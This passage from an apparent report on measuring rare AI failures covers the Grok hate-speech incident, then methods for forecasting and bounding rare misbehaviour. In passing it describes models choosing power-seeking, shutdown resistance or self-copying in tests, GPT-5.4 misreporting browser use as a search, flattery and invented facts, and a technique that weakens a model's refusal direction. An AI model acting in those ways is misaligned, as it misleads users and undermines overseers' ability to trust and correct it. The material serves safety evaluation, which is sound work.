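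xAI says the update was live for 16 hours, which would mean it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. NPR's reporting supports that end time, since Grok appeared to stop posting text that afternoon. xAI also says it noticed the problem that morning, so by its own timeline Grok kept replying for roughly three hours or more after the company knew.

xAI contained the failure by suspending Grok's replies and deleting posts. AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) says the deletions came several hours after the posts appeared. The company also announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a filter on finished replies. Czopek asked xAI what steps it was taking and got no answer, so there is no public evidence of how well the filter worked. Later, xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

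A toxicity classifier would probably have flagged the praise for Hitler. It might have missed the remark about the surname, which is offensive only to a reader who knows the meme behind it. Even so, the number of flagged posts per hour should have risen sharply after the update. People had already noticed the posts, so the weak part was the fallback. Automatically suspending public replies when the number of flagged posts passed a threshold could have saved hours. Replaying hostile threads through the new prompt before release might have prevented the incident, provided the test used the whole prompt, including anything other code adds to it.

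Deleting the posts didn't keep their content out of Grok's later prompts. On 9 July, xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to a company note quoted by Willison (2025). xAI changed the prompts again. The meme had reached a different model through a search result, with no hostile thread and no need for an instruction to match anyone's tone. Liu and colleagues' finding that Grok 4.1 rarely continues harmful text from a tool wouldn't cover this case either, because Grok 4 was looking up a fact about itself, not imitating the meme's style.

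## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If a developer tests 10,000 independent replies and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million replies would contain some 3,000 failures. The bound comes from the chance of a clean test. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, for large n,

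p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

A clean test result provides less evidence about rarer failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should shift someone's beliefs. On a test of 520 harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%.

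A developer would need 30 million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in ten million. Several newer methods need far fewer trials because they measure how close the model came to failing.

### Elicitation probability

A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. Two queries that both drew a refusal might have elicitation probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion.

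The largest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries, one with an elicitation probability of 0.3 and the rest with probabilities of one in a billion. The expected number of failures is 0.3001, and nearly all of it comes from the one bad query. A random test set of 1,000 queries would include that query only 1% of the time. The developer therefore has to estimate the largest elicitation probability among far more queries than the test set contains.

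Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. If p_i is the elicitation probability of query i, this is 1 − Π_i (1 − p_i).

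Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

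The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The share of queries that score above ψ, written S(ψ), then falls exponentially at high scores, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

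ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast for the worst of n queries is then p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)). Jones and colleagues fit a and b to only the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The straight line through these two points implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by two thirds, where p is the elicitation probability.

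| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test set |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test set |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The theory doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel distribution is the right choice among the three. Jones and colleagues support the choice with an analogy to training, in which a model's error falls predictably as computation increases. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts were.

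### Accuracy of the forecasts

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They then computed the probability that each of four Claude models, all now superseded, would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This takes one run of the model per query, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities.

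The other tests concerned misaligned actions in ordinary use. The queries were 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so typical queries largely determine its forecast for the worst ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

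| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large, a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

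How the method compares with the baseline depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test queries, the method's average error at 90,000 queries was 1.2, against 2.5 for the baseline. With 100 test queries and a target of 10,000, the baseline did slightly better (2.10 against 2.15), probably because ten queries out of 100 are not extreme enough.

The very small error for misaligned actions makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. On some questions, a system prompt in the test set had already made the misaligned option the more likely one, so there was little left to forecast. On the remaining questions, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

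The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure of danger, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term. The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. When the highest elicitation probability passed 0.5 only in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. But 100 replies are too few to measure a probability of one in 10,000, and sampling enough for every query would take a lot of compute.

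### Estimating the risk of one query with fewer samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models with safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate with single replies but reached 63.9% with 10,000, a difference between the two models that single replies did not show.

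Their method, importance sampling, avoids most of this work by drawing replies from a less safe copy of the model and correcting for the difference:

1. Make the copy by weakening the part of the hidden state associated with refusal, so that harmful replies become common.
2. Sample k replies from the copy and have a judge model mark each one as harmful or not.
3. Weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy.

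If p(x) is the probability of reply x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the copy, the estimate is

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] h(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 100 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful and that the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the developer had sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harm at all.

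The copy must not differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few rare replies dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or have the copy write only the opening of a reply and the original finish it. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

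The method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for inventing facts and flattering the user, two failures that can occur without a harmful request, though that test had only 20 queries for each.

The comparison with ordinary sampling can't confirm the smallest estimates, which go as low as five in a trillion. Even if the true risk is one in 10,000, 10,000 ordinary samples have a 37% chance of containing no harmful reply, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose samples contained none.

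The most worrying result is that rewording a request can greatly raise the estimated risk. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewrite raised the estimated risk for the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who ask the same thing differently.

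Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of the tested queries exceed a risk of 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. The predictions closely matched the results, but the test was easy because Angell and colleagues had split the 7,725 rewrites at random, 30% for testing and 70% for checking the prediction. Nearly every "unseen" query was therefore a rewording of a request already in the test set. The formula also can't predict a risk higher than that of the worst tested query, because F is 1 from that point on. The straight line that Jones and colleagues fit extends further, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining it with their own estimates.

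### Bounds that do not depend on sampling

Both methods give estimates that vary with the sample. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute bounds on the probability that the reply to one prompt is acceptable, and the true value always lies between them. BEAVER needs a checker, a fixed program or classifier that marks each complete reply as acceptable or not. It then explores the possible replies as a branching tree:

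1. Start with an empty reply, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable reply, finished or not, that is still unresolved. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is finished, run the checker.
3. Repeat until every unresolved reply has a probability below a set tolerance or the computing budget runs out.

At any point, the lower bound on the probability of an acceptable reply is the total probability of the replies found acceptable, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those found unacceptable. If these totals are 0.55 and 0.15, the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.55 and 0.85, with the remaining 0.30 unresolved.

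Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters for toxic text, insecure code and leaked email addresses. Each task had 300 prompts, each combining a request with an adversarial system prompt. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is provably below 90%, safe if it is provably at least 90%, and open otherwise. For Llama 3.3 70B on the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 20 open. With the same budget, a method that drew random replies and added up their probabilities certified only 34 as risky. On insecure code, BEAVER left 120 to 161 prompts open, depending on the model.

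BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt, with replies limited to 16 or 32 tokens. Longer replies take more computation because the number of branches grows quickly with length. BEAVER also requires the model's token probabilities, and its bounds hold only at a temperature of 1.

BEAVER's results are certain but imprecise. A prompt labeled "safe" can still produce an unacceptable reply one time in ten. To certify a risk below one in 10,000, BEAVER would have to resolve 99.99% of the probability, but on the toxicity task it typically left more than 20% unresolved, so it is better at proving that a prompt is dangerous than at ruling out a rare failure.

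### Whether future queries resemble the tested ones

BEAVER's bounds apply to the prompts it checks, and conclusions about other prompts are justified only if the checked ones are representative. The forecasts also depend on a representative sample. Jones and colleagues tested them on larger numbers of queries but not different kinds, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this assumption on real ChatGPT traffic. They took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. They used the share of replacements that showed a given misbehaviour as the forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same graders on the new model's actual conversations.

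OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several GPT-5 models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

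Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as in how each ran the model and its tools. If the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the change in users' queries would have thrown the estimates off by a factor of at most about 2.5. That is reassuring for routine updates, but each model replaced a similar one in the same product, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the result would hold after a sudden change in model capabilities.

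For GPT-5.4, forecasts from simulation beat the assumption that rates would stay the same on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates changed by at least half for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the forecasts beat the assumption on eight of those.

### Whether the judge recognises the harm

All these methods count whatever the judge flags, so a different judge would give a different failure rate for the same model, as Kaur points out. When failures are rare, most of the judge's flags can be false alarms, as with guards, which would make the estimated rate much too high. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the estimated rate for that harm will be zero however many replies the developer samples. BEAVER's proofs don't correct these errors, because they treat the checker's verdict as correct.

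Some failures are hard to judge from the reply alone. The graders that Williams and colleagues used for deception and similar behaviour also read the model's written reasoning. That reasoning may become less informative if future models reason less openly.

### Acting on a forecast

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and using the fitted line to forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. Suppose the developer in the earlier example wants no query to have an elicitation probability above 1%. The line reaches 1% at about 51,000 queries, so at 10,000 queries a day, the developer has about five days to fix the problem.

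A stricter guard could bring the forecast within the limit. To check, the developer would measure the elicitation probabilities again with the guard running, count only the harmful replies that get through, and fit a new line. Repeating this at several guard thresholds would show the loosest one that keeps the forecast within the limit. If the developer trained the guard on the worst queries from the first test, the second test needs new queries, or the forecast will be too low.

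The limit also needs a wide margin. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were wrong by a factor of about 22 on average, so a developer who wants to stay below 1% might require a forecast below 0.045%. Even then the risk could exceed 1%, because the forecast has no stated probability of being right. A certified bound on value at risk has one, but it ignores losses beyond its quantile, which the forecast covers. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work and tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six.

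The forecasts were only moderately useful in one test of practical decisions. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for generating attack queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

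Another option is to make the system easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting method to agents and fine-tunes them so that a small set of tasks better predicts the worst case in deployment.

### Failures that nobody thought to measure

An elicitation probability is the probability of a particular behaviour, so someone has to name the behaviour before estimating its probability. A developer who measured only reckless financial advice after harmful demonstrations would have had no forecast for Gemini's advice to abandon friends and family.

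Williams and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by having an automated auditor search the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. The audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging, but they ran the test after they knew about the problem, and it involved only one fairly common behaviour. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

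An audit can find only what occurs in its sample. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Even if it did appear, the auditor would have to recognise that one conversation among a million as a new kind of failure.
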